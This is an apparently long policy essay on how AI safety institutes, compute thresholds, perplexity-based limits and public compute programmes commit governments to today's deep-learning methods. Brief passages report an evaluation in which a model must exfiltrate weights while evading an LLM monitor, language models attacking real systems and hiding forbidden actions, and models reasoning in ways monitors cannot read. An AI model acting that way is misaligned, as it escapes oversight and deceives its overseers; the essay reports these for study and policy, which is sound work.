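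The AI Security Institute also chose advisers who favor different methods. Two of the seven, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, endorse the search for provable guarantees. A third, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. A fourth, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build a different kind of AI.

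The second round did not open as planned. The UK government promised one in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the first grants, and the institute later said it expected to open the round in summer 2026. By August, the institute said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The Alignment Project was therefore open to different methods but committed to the field only briefly. A research group that had narrowly missed a grant and kept its team together to try again would have had to find another funder.

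### How an institute commits without saying so

The British institute's daily work is much less open to different kinds of AI than its list of dangers. Its staff have built more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills, and they have security experts question models by hand because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. Another set of 50 tasks measures whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting a language model acting as judge. These tests assume a system that follows written instructions, uses ordinary software and has weights that can be stolen.

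The same is true of the institute's people and its access to models. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has priority access to leading models through partnerships with companies. To evaluate a very different kind of AI, it would need new tests, different specialists and an agreement with a developer it might never have dealt with. It could probably write the tests in months, but finding the specialists could take years.

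Some of its methods would still work after such a change. For example, the institute borrowed fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries. An analyst starts with an accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The method works for any machine, whatever is inside it.

Laws can commit an institute too, by determining which systems are reported to it. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Such thresholds are easy to check and made sense when companies improved models mainly by using more computation for training. They would miss a dangerous system that needed little computation to train, whether it came from a new paradigm or from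 better methods within deep learning.

The second possibility has already happened. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He also acknowledged that the threshold could miss capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that McCandlish said only "most", so the company's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶.

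Lowering the threshold may not help for long. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁶ in a year, and 10²⁵ about two years after that. A threshold ten times lower would therefore give regulators about two more years.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, wanted AI companies to agree on limits on their systems' capabilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

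Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose that at four points in a sentence, it gives the token that actually comes next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is 2.83. The model's perplexity is 2.83, so on average it was as uncertain as someone guessing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

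log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*

Here *n* = *N*. Engineers also call this number the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A lower number means better predictions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict. If he is right, a single number, perplexity, can track progress even when AI systems do much of the research themselves. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that further transformative abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain about each token as about a coin toss.

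OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A model would have taken 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, leaving a public institute little time to agree on what to test.

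Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the publication but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. He compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal score of general capability. The scores below come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

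| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly finds that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously through later training.

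Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by adjusting their training so that a model scored worse without becoming weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to teach a model to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

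The measure is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 160. The first has a log-perplexity of 1.0 and the second 0.75, so the second looks much better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this would stop Anthropic's models first. OpenAI employees correctly replied that this was easy to adjust for. One way is to divide the loss by the number of characters. Agreeing on the test material is harder, because OpenAI's sample comes from its own private code.

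Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer one measure over another, and the capability scores in Kaplan's comparison are Anthropic's own. His main objection still seems correct, because perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Perplexity is useful as one of several indicators, since it showed an acceleration that the public didn't know about. But a limit based only on perplexity would commit regulators to a technical paradigm even more narrowly than a compute threshold does, because perplexity covers one stage of training for one kind of system. A machine that learned to plan without predicting text would have no perplexity, so the limit would also give companies a reason to build one.

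Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's separate proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, suggests measuring how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Most of these measures would still make sense if the technology changed, because they concern what a system can do or how a company uses it. But outsiders would need access inside the company to check them, which Anthropic plans to allow.

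### The case for choosing an agenda

Nearly all the AI systems now causing concern are language models. Lindsey (2026) acknowledges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other language models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. A government needs people who can investigate such cases now, and they must know language models very well.

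This expertise takes a critical mass of staff. Suppose an institute divided 100 researchers equally among five kinds of AI, and each kind needed all 100 for the best chance of useful results. On the S-shaped curve that Kitcher uses for methods that need a critical mass, each group would have about 10% of that chance. Four of the groups might also have nothing dangerous to test. Thorough knowledge of one kind of system would at least let the institute challenge what companies say about it, which it couldn't do with superficial knowledge of all five.

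The speed of AI progress is another reason to choose an agenda, though a weaker one than it seems. If companies build far more capable language models within two or three years, research on an alternative that takes ten will come too late to affect them. But faster AI research might also lead sooner to a method that makes the institute's expertise obsolete. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could begin as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

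### Why an institute might refuse to choose

Experts agree much more about which topics belong to AI safety than about which deserve funding. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which had more than 100 contributors from 11 countries, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them in use. Rival governments and companies could accept this list partly because it covers almost everyone's research, but an institute can't use it to decide how to divide a budget.

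A survey published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, comes closer to a ranking. In it, 53 specialists rated the importance and tractability of 105 research areas, and several kinds of evaluation and the oversight of AI agents did well. This is useful evidence for an institute that has already decided to study language models. But 53 people is a small sample for so many areas, and most of them presumably study current systems, so they were unlikely to favor research whose value doesn't depend on those systems. In a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, few alignment researchers thought their field was on track to solve the problem before human-level AI arrives. An institute that simply defers to the majority of researchers is therefore relying on people who mostly doubt that the present approach will be enough.

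Researchers who choose the same methods can also miss the same problems. Many safety tests depend on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than an earlier model's. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further.

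Agendas also change for reasons unrelated to research. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name four months later, and both governments moved their institutes closer to national security. No experiment had shown that the previous topics were unimportant. A new minister may discard a detailed agenda, which could be a reason not to spend effort on one. But a firm commitment, with contracts that outlast a minister, is also one of the few ways to protect research from such changes.

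### If an institute had promised to explain neural networks

Anthropic's interpretability team originally wanted to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research on how models think. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and the company needed to investigate misbehavior by its own models and find ways to monitor reasoning that the models no longer wrote down.

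Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems and checking progress by experiment. Two rival companies left the same research program within about a year of each other, though the second team knew about the first's decision and may have been influenced by it.

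Suppose a government had founded an institute in 2023 to explain neural networks completely by 2030. The institute had hired 40 specialists and reported each year on how much of a network they had explained. Anthropic could change direction by giving its staff different work. To change direction in December 2026, the public institute would have had to rewrite its targets, renegotiate its grants and explain to the legislature why it was abandoning its purpose. A three-year grant awarded in early 2025 would still have had more than a year to run.

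The director might well have carried on because stopping was embarrassing, as officials did with the Clinch River reactor. But she could also have had a good reason. Some of Anthropic's reasons for changing came from being a company with products in use, whereas a public institute has no customers and can wait longer for results. Once the two companies had left, the institute might also have been the largest remaining funder of the original aim, so its money would have made more difference than before. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which warns against judging such research by its immediate usefulness, would support her decision.

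The difficulty of the science, however, would have affected the institute as much as it affected Anthropic. The director should have asked whether her researchers were explaining a growing share of what networks do, or larger models were getting harder to explain faster than the methods improved. If the methods were falling behind, she should have seen the companies' departure as a warning rather than an opportunity. A sensible compromise would have been to keep perhaps ten of the 40 researchers on complete explanation and move the rest to monitoring, where they could have used much of what they had learned. An official promise to explain everything by 2030 would have made that compromise look like failure.

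### Duties that need different commitments

An institute that tests AI systems has to commit to the ones people are using. At present these are language models that act as agents, and the institute needs the staff, tests and company agreements to examine them thoroughly. If companies started selling systems that weren't based on deep learning, the institute would have to test those instead. A few of its staff should therefore keep track of systems that its present tests can't measure, so that it has some warning of such a change.

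An institute should commit less firmly to a paradigm when it advises on the law, because a legislature may take years to correct a bad definition. It can use training compute and perplexity as inexpensive ways to decide which systems to examine more closely. It should also be able to examine a system that falls below the threshold but does something alarming.

An institute can reasonably choose a few agendas for its own research. Twenty researchers working on one problem may achieve something, and if they are wrong, most of the field is still working on other things. The risk grows with the institute's share of the funding and would be serious in a small country where one institute pays for nearly all the safety research.

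Institutes can fund long-term research without committing to current systems. The people awarding the grants don't have to be able to do the work themselves, and a theorist at one university doesn't need the same equipment as a psychologist at another. But the grants need a budget that can't be diverted to urgent testing. Even at Anthropic, which has far more money than any safety institute, researchers moved away from a long-term aim partly because they had to deal with current incidents. The Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications without prescribing a method, so researchers evidently don't need a government to choose one for them, though they need to know whether there will be another round of funding.

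## Should shared compute be built around today's deep learning?

A safety institute can redirect much of its grant money within a year or two, but a government that buys a large computer usually keeps it for about six years. The government can't foresee most of the research the computer will be used for, yet its choice of machine affects which ideas researchers can practically try.

A public AI computer commits its owner to a technical paradigm through its chips, its software and its rules for allocating time. The chips make some calculations fast and others slow. The software determines how much programming a researcher must do before starting, and the rules determine whose work runs. The rules are the easiest to change, because an agency can rewrite them for the next round of applications.

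Software is harder to judge. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit developed by Meta that runs on chips from several manufacturers. But much of the code underneath relies on CUDA, which Nvidia wrote for its own GPUs. Researchers who use only PyTorch's standard functions can often switch to another company's chips without much trouble, but those who have written custom CUDA code may have to rewrite it.

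### Why accelerators favor some methods

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix, which is a rectangular table of weights. With 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that takes 16 million multiplications for each piece of text. The matrix is dense, meaning nearly all its entries are nonzero. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once.

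Moving weights from memory to the arithmetic units takes longer than multiplying them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU released in 2022, can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.4 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. Keeping its arithmetic units busy requires using each weight about 300 times per read. A network that processes 500 pieces of text together does this easily, but a method that uses each number only once per read leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

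GPUs also save circuitry by giving the same instruction to a group of processing lanes, 32 at a time on Nvidia's chips. If half the lanes need to do one thing and half another, the chip does them in turn, leaving half the lanes idle each time. In the worst case, after five such splits, only one lane in 32 is working at a time.

Programs that search through possibilities tend to run badly on GPUs because each step depends on the last and different branches soon need different instructions. Networks modeled closely on the brain, in which only a few neurons are active at once, also tend to run badly on GPUs, as do programs that follow links through a large, irregular set of data. This affects safety research because a language model running on GPUs can suggest a proof that a system meets its specification, but the software that checks the proof runs on ordinary processors (CPUs).

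### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this problem its name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For example, Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837 but never finished building it, partly because nobody could make the parts precisely enough. Engineers had to work out many of the same ideas again a century later, when they had electronics.

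Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but their computers were poor at large matrix multiplications. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Software had mattered too, since languages such as Lisp and Prolog made it easier to work on symbolic AI than on neural networks.

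Hooker thought a new lottery might be under way. Capsule networks, which group neurons to represent how the parts of an object fit together, needed operations other than the usual matrix multiplications. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on accelerators. Hooker warned that specialized chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path". A new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so few researchers could build one to suit an unusual idea.

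The historical examples show that hardware can delay a good idea, but not how often. We know about neural networks because they eventually succeeded, and we can't count the better ideas that nobody managed to test. A lack of data also held neural networks back.

One reply is that a good idea can usually be adapted to the available hardware. Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains*, argues against Hooker's view by comparing deep learning with the brain. The two look different mostly because GPUs and neurons are good at different operations, yet both work. If that is right, researchers who have to use GPUs will miss particular designs more often than whole abilities.

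The worry also applies to some methods more than others. Chips specialized for transformers are more likely to cause researchers to neglect methods based on search or sparse activity than text diffusion, in which a model writes a passage by repeatedly refining a rough version of all of it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that such chips could cause researchers to neglect text diffusion, but text diffusion models usually contain transformers themselves and process many words at once, so GPUs suit them well.

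Two Google DeepMind engineers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, give arguments for and against standardizing hardware in an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. If everyone uses similar machines, each improvement to them helps the whole field, and ideas compete on more equal terms. However, chips that are better suited to certain methods make those methods dominant, and manufacturers then build even more specialized chips for them. The engineers favor making accelerators more flexible over building exotic machines. GPUs are the precedent, because Nvidia made its graphics chips programmable enough for scientific work before researchers needed them for deep learning.

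Public buyers have little influence over how flexible chips become, but they can decide whether to buy only one kind.

### The American research resource

Congress requested a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) from a task force of 12 experts. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) called for a mix of CPUs, GPUs and commercial cloud services, and at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion weights. The balance would depend on what computing centers offered when they competed for funding. The report put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

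The task force was more definite about software, recommending a standard set of programs at every site, based on whatever AI researchers used most. This would have made it easy to move work between machines but helped least with unpopular methods. The task force also recommended spending $750 million on new equipment every two years and keeping each machine for six years, so that the resource would always have some recent hardware.

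The pilot that began in January 2024 was much smaller and relied on machines the government already had. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research center, estimated that these machines could do as much computing as about 5,000 H100s. But 87.5% of that capacity came from Summit, a supercomputer due to close in October 2024. Without Summit, the pilot had the equivalent of about 625 H100s, and much of that was in use for other science. By comparison, Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

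Companies donated more. NSF lists $24 million of computing on Nvidia's cloud service and $20 million of credits for Microsoft's. Voltage Park gave one million H100 hours, equivalent to running 114 of the chips nonstop for a year.

Two years later, the federal machines included several generations of GPUs. The counts below come from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The counts exclude sites that gave no figures, and NAIRR projects get only part of each machine's time.

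| Hardware | First sold | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and Grace Hopper GPUs | 2022–23 | 1,360 |
| Nvidia A100 and A40 GPUs | 2020 | About 1,300 |
| Nvidia V100 and RTX 5000 GPUs | 2017–18 | 832 |
| Intel Gaudi accelerators | 2019 | 336 |
| Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq systems | Various | A handful |

The systems in the last row are at Pittsburgh and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate, and ALCF, Argonne's computing center, says the latest model has 900,000 cores. Argonne aims to learn how usable such machines are and how to combine them with its supercomputers, which is a sensible reason to own a few.

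These machines add less variety than they seem to, because their makers designed all of them mainly for neural networks. Some handle irregular calculations better than a GPU, but buying them mostly reduces a program's dependence on one supplier. Someone working on logical search would probably get more from the resource's ordinary CPUs, or from a system at Texas A&M University that lets users combine different processors.

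NAIRR's rules are fairly open. Anyone at an eligible American institution can propose a project with an AI component in under three pages. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee then matches successful projects to machines. The examples given of suitable work include testing novel AI hardware. But reviewers also judge a project's readiness and its "potential for near-term progress", which is harder to show for a method that nobody has run at scale.

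The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026 NSF made the resource permanent by establishing an operations center at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with help from its counterpart in Texas. The center will run a single portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply the machines. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it will receive $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, compared with the $55 million to $65 million a year the task force wanted for this job alone. The money isn't meant to buy a fleet of computers, so the United States has made a lasting commitment to an organization but hardly any to particular chips.

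### Britain and Europe

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) owns fewer kinds of machine but a much larger main one. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU with a GPU, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. AIRR's first Cambridge machine, Dawn, had 1,024 Intel GPUs. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times as powerful with AMD chips, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). AIRR now offers time on Isambard-AI and a Cambridge machine named Zenith, and *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Intel and Nvidia as partners.

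Britain has therefore bought from three chip makers but stayed with GPUs. It plans to buy many more, and its technology department has committed over £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030 (DSIT, 2026).

Access is free, and most researchers start small. A trial award gives up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run four or five GPUs continuously. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes these awards as suitable for testing novel algorithms. The largest awards in 2026, according to UKRI's *AI Open Access call*, were for 1.4 million hours on Isambard-AI, which is about 3% of what the machine can supply in a year. That call favored scientific subjects such as materials, medicine and nuclear fusion.

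A sensible rule can favor an established method. Under UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route*, a middle tier, applicants get their full award only after showing that their use of the machine is "feasible and scalable". This stops people from wasting hundreds of thousands of hours on programs that don't work, but a method that needs a different kind of chip will fail the test however good it is. A public computer with enough CPUs could avoid this by letting such applicants show that their method improves with more CPU time.

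The European Union instead spreads large machines among its members, with attached centers called AI factories that help companies and researchers use them. JUPITER in Germany opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. LUMI in Finland has almost 12,000 AMD GPUs.

| | United States: NAIRR | Britain: AIRR | Europe: JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | About 3,500 Nvidia GPUs across many sites, plus donated cloud time | 5,448 Nvidia chips, plus AMD GPUs | About 24,000 Nvidia chips |
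| Public money | $35 million over five years for operations; agencies fund machines separately | £225 million announced for Isambard-AI, and over £1 billion for expansion by 2030 | About €500 million, including six years of operation |
| Access | Short proposals with peer review; results must be open | Free, usually with a trial before a larger award | Competitive calls, with free time for small companies' AI research |

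All three are built around GPUs, and they differ mainly in how many suppliers they use and how much one project can get.

### Reasons to buy mostly GPUs

Most people who apply for time on an AI computer work on deep learning, and the tools they know were made for GPUs. A center that buys something else has to pay programmers to rewrite those tools or leave its users to do it. Researchers choose topics they have the equipment for, so demand depends partly on supply. But to serve this year's users, a program has to buy for the work they do now, even if different equipment might have led them to other topics.

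Safety researchers have an even better reason to want GPUs, because they need to study the systems companies are selling. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project at Northeastern University that uses the resource's H100s to let outside researchers see how large language models process information internally. A team in Louisiana used the resource to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Both projects need hardware that runs language models well.

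Public funding is also small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Data Insights* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost four times what the task force wanted for NAIRR over six years. A public program that splits its budget among several kinds of hardware may be unable to run a large model on any of them.

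Experience with unusual chips is not encouraging either. *Who remembers capsule networks*, from the investor newsletter Air Street Press, notes that companies and governments have spent billions of dollars on chips that imitate the brain and have got little of practical use so far. Such chips could still work, but a public computing center with a few million dollars to spare is unlikely to succeed where those companies and governments failed.

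### Reasons to keep some variety

A program that depends on one supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and changes of plan. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that Nvidia received about 80% of the world's spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. It also finds that some of Google's chips do more than twice as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's best, but the comparison uses Google's production costs, so it overstates what an outside buyer would save. Even a buyer that prefers Nvidia can bargain better if its users' software also runs on AMD or Google chips.

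Donations create a similar dependence. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services as "on pause" for NAIRR users, while Microsoft's and Voltage Park's were still available. Donated time is useful, but a researcher can't rely on it for a three-year project.

The other reason is that some methods may never be tested fairly. A small public investment could matter because companies have little reason to make it. The money should go toward whatever is holding a method back, which may not be a shortage of exotic chips. A team with a promising search method might need 2,000 CPU cores and a good programmer for a year. A testbed like Argonne's is more useful for checking whether a new accelerator does what its maker promises.

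These arguments support different purchases. Dependence on Nvidia is a reason to buy other companies' GPUs. These can make up a large share of the total because most deep learning programs will run on them. The risk of missing a method justifies only a small reserve, because most untried methods won't work.

### How quickly a machine ages

A computer doesn't slow down much as it gets older, but the same money soon buys a much better one. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a machine bought two years from now would do 2.2 times as much per dollar as one bought today, and a machine bought in six years would do almost 11 times as much. The improvement comes in bursts. Performance per dollar hardly rose from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's next generation took over.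 Spending on Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

A public machine also shrinks relative to everyone else's. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If a government bought 1% of the computing power sold in one quarter, at that rate its machine would equal 0.16% of the computing power sold in a quarter two years later. Researchers could still run small experiments on it, but they would find it harder to study models near the frontier.

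This makes a hardware commitment shorter than Japan's was in the 1980s. ICOT spent years developing its machines, while a ministry that buys GPUs gets a finished product and will want to replace it within about six years, whatever happens in AI research. PyTorch should also make it easier to switch machines, much as a standard language did for users of DARPA's Lisp machines.

The commitment can still last much longer than any one machine. If a center always buys whatever runs its users' existing programs best, it will replace GPUs with more GPUs and train another group of students to use them, and each purchase will be easy to defend. Because the hardware is short-lived, officials regularly get a chance to choose something different, but they have to take it deliberately.

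### Spending a budget of 100

Suppose a government has 100 to spend on hardware over six years. It could spend it all on GPUs immediately. Or it could buy in three equal rounds, now and after two and four years, each time spending 30 on GPUs and reserving 10% of the round, a little over 3, for other hardware.

One unit of computing is what 1 buys today. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, the second round buys 30 × 1.49², or 67 units, and the third buys 30 × 1.49⁴, or 148 units. The table shows the GPU capacity in use and the total over six years, measured in units multiplied by years, assuming every machine lasts at least six years. It ignores electricity, staff and discounts for large orders.

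| Plan | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4 | Years 5–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Three equal rounds, all GPUs | 33 | 107 | 272 | 825 |
| Three equal rounds, 10% for other hardware | 30 | 97 | 244 | 742 |
| Half in the first round, 10% for other hardware | 45 | 95 | 206 | 692 |

Buying in three equal rounds with a reserve provides 24% more GPU computing than buying everything at once. The reserve takes up about 83 units over the six years, much less than the program gains by waiting for better chips. After the first round, officials still have two-thirds of the budget to spend on what they have learned their users need.

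But the program gives up 70% of its early capacity, and its users don't catch up with the cumulative computing of the all-at-once plan until just after the fifth year. They are also limited to smaller single experiments for four years, because it is hard to train one model efficiently across machines of different generations. The largest machine in the staged plan has 67 units in years three and four, compared with 100 in the all-at-once plan. If the most important safety research has to happen in the next two years, more computing in year six does little to make up for the lost early capacity.

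The result also depends on how fast chips improve, which Epoch AI puts at 36% to 66% a year. At 36%, the staged plan with a reserve provides about 607 units, hardly more than buying at once. If chips improved by only 6% a year, as they did from 2023 to mid-2024, it would provide 391. Spending half the money in the first round is a reasonable compromise for a government that can't predict how fast chips will improve or how urgent the research will be, since it gives users 45 units immediately and still beats buying everything at once if the average trend holds.

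If the budget were £100 million, a 10% reserve would provide only £10 million over six years. That is less than the lowest cost in Hooker's range for developing a new chip, so the program couldn't develop its own hardware. It could buy a few test systems, or many CPUs and programmers' time to adapt unusual methods to them. If nobody proposes a good use for the reserve in one round, officials could save it for the next, when it would buy more.

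## Should public money back alternatives to today's leading AI methods?

A reserve of unusual hardware is useful only if somebody has an unusual method to run on it. Governments can also fund such methods directly. The usual argument for doing so is that public money makes more difference when it funds work that would not happen otherwise. If companies spend $400 billion a year on deep learning, the €125 million that Germany is spending on a competition for new AI methods would cover about three hours of that spending. The same money might decide whether anyone seriously tries a method that has no other backer.

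### Why is a method neglected?

The argument works only if extra money for deep learning would achieve little. This is probably true of money spent making language models more capable, but less true of money spent finding out whether they are safe, because companies have less reason to pay for that work. A grant from Britain's Alignment Project to study current models could make as much difference as a grant for a new kind of AI.

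The argument also assumes that nobody else would pay for the alternative, but investors have recently been willing to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, raised $1.03 billion for AMI, a company less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI promises technology that can navigate the real world better than products like ChatGPT, and its investors include Nvidia, which profits from current methods. A famous founder can evidently raise more than most governments would offer. Public money will matter more to researchers who are unknown to investors, or whose methods are unlikely to lead to a product soon.

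A neglected method may also be a bad one. Suppose 10 of 100 untried methods would work, and investors fund 80% of those and 10% of the rest. That leaves 2 methods that would work and 81 that would not. A public fund that picked at random from the remaining methods would have a 2.4% chance of finding one that works, compared with 10% before the investors chose.

That calculation applies only if investors judged the methods by how likely they were to work. If they turned down everything that would take more than five years to pay off, a slow method they rejected still has about its original 10% chance. An official should find out why a method lacks money. It may run badly on GPUs, or its benefits may go to the public rather than its owner, and neither is evidence that it doesn't work. It is a worse sign if several capable groups tried the method at a reasonable scale and gave up, although many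 people also gave up on neural networks before they succeeded.

Even if a publicly funded method works, it might not have the effect a government wants, because large companies can copy it. A method that learned as much with a tenth of the computation would save a lot of electricity. It would also let more people build dangerous systems, and those systems could fall below the legal thresholds for training computation.

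### Germany's competition for new methods

SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is running Europe's largest open test of this idea with published rules. Its Next Frontier AI Challenge pays teams to turn new approaches into companies over 24 months. SPRIND (2026) announced the first ten teams on July 17, 2026, after receiving applications from more than 30 countries.

| Stage | Teams | Maximum for each | Maximum in total |
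|---|---|---|---|
| First, July 2026 to February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Second | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Third, ending in autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million, and SPRIND takes no shares in return. SPRIND then plans to help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each from public and private investors. Its stated goal is three European laboratories that can compete with the world's leading ones.

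SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) describes the approaches of ten teams. Three are German, two each come from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one is Italian. Some are building world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, for use in robots. Others are working on algorithms that invent industrial hardware, systems that read live measurements from machines, or systems that keep learning from every interaction. Others are trying to automate scientific discovery, and one is trying to make language models more efficient with a network that learns from the weights of other networks instead of from text.

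To qualify, each team had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on one or more important measures, such as data needs, energy use or the ability to learn continuously. This rule keeps out small refinements, but it is a weak test of whether a method is better overall, because a system could use a tenth of the energy and be worse at everything else.

Current methods are also improving quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a method ten times cheaper than the models of July 2026 would lose its advantage by about June 2027, more than a year before the competition ends, unless it also improved. Continuous learning is a more durable target because falling prices don't provide it, though a tenfold improvement in it is harder to define.

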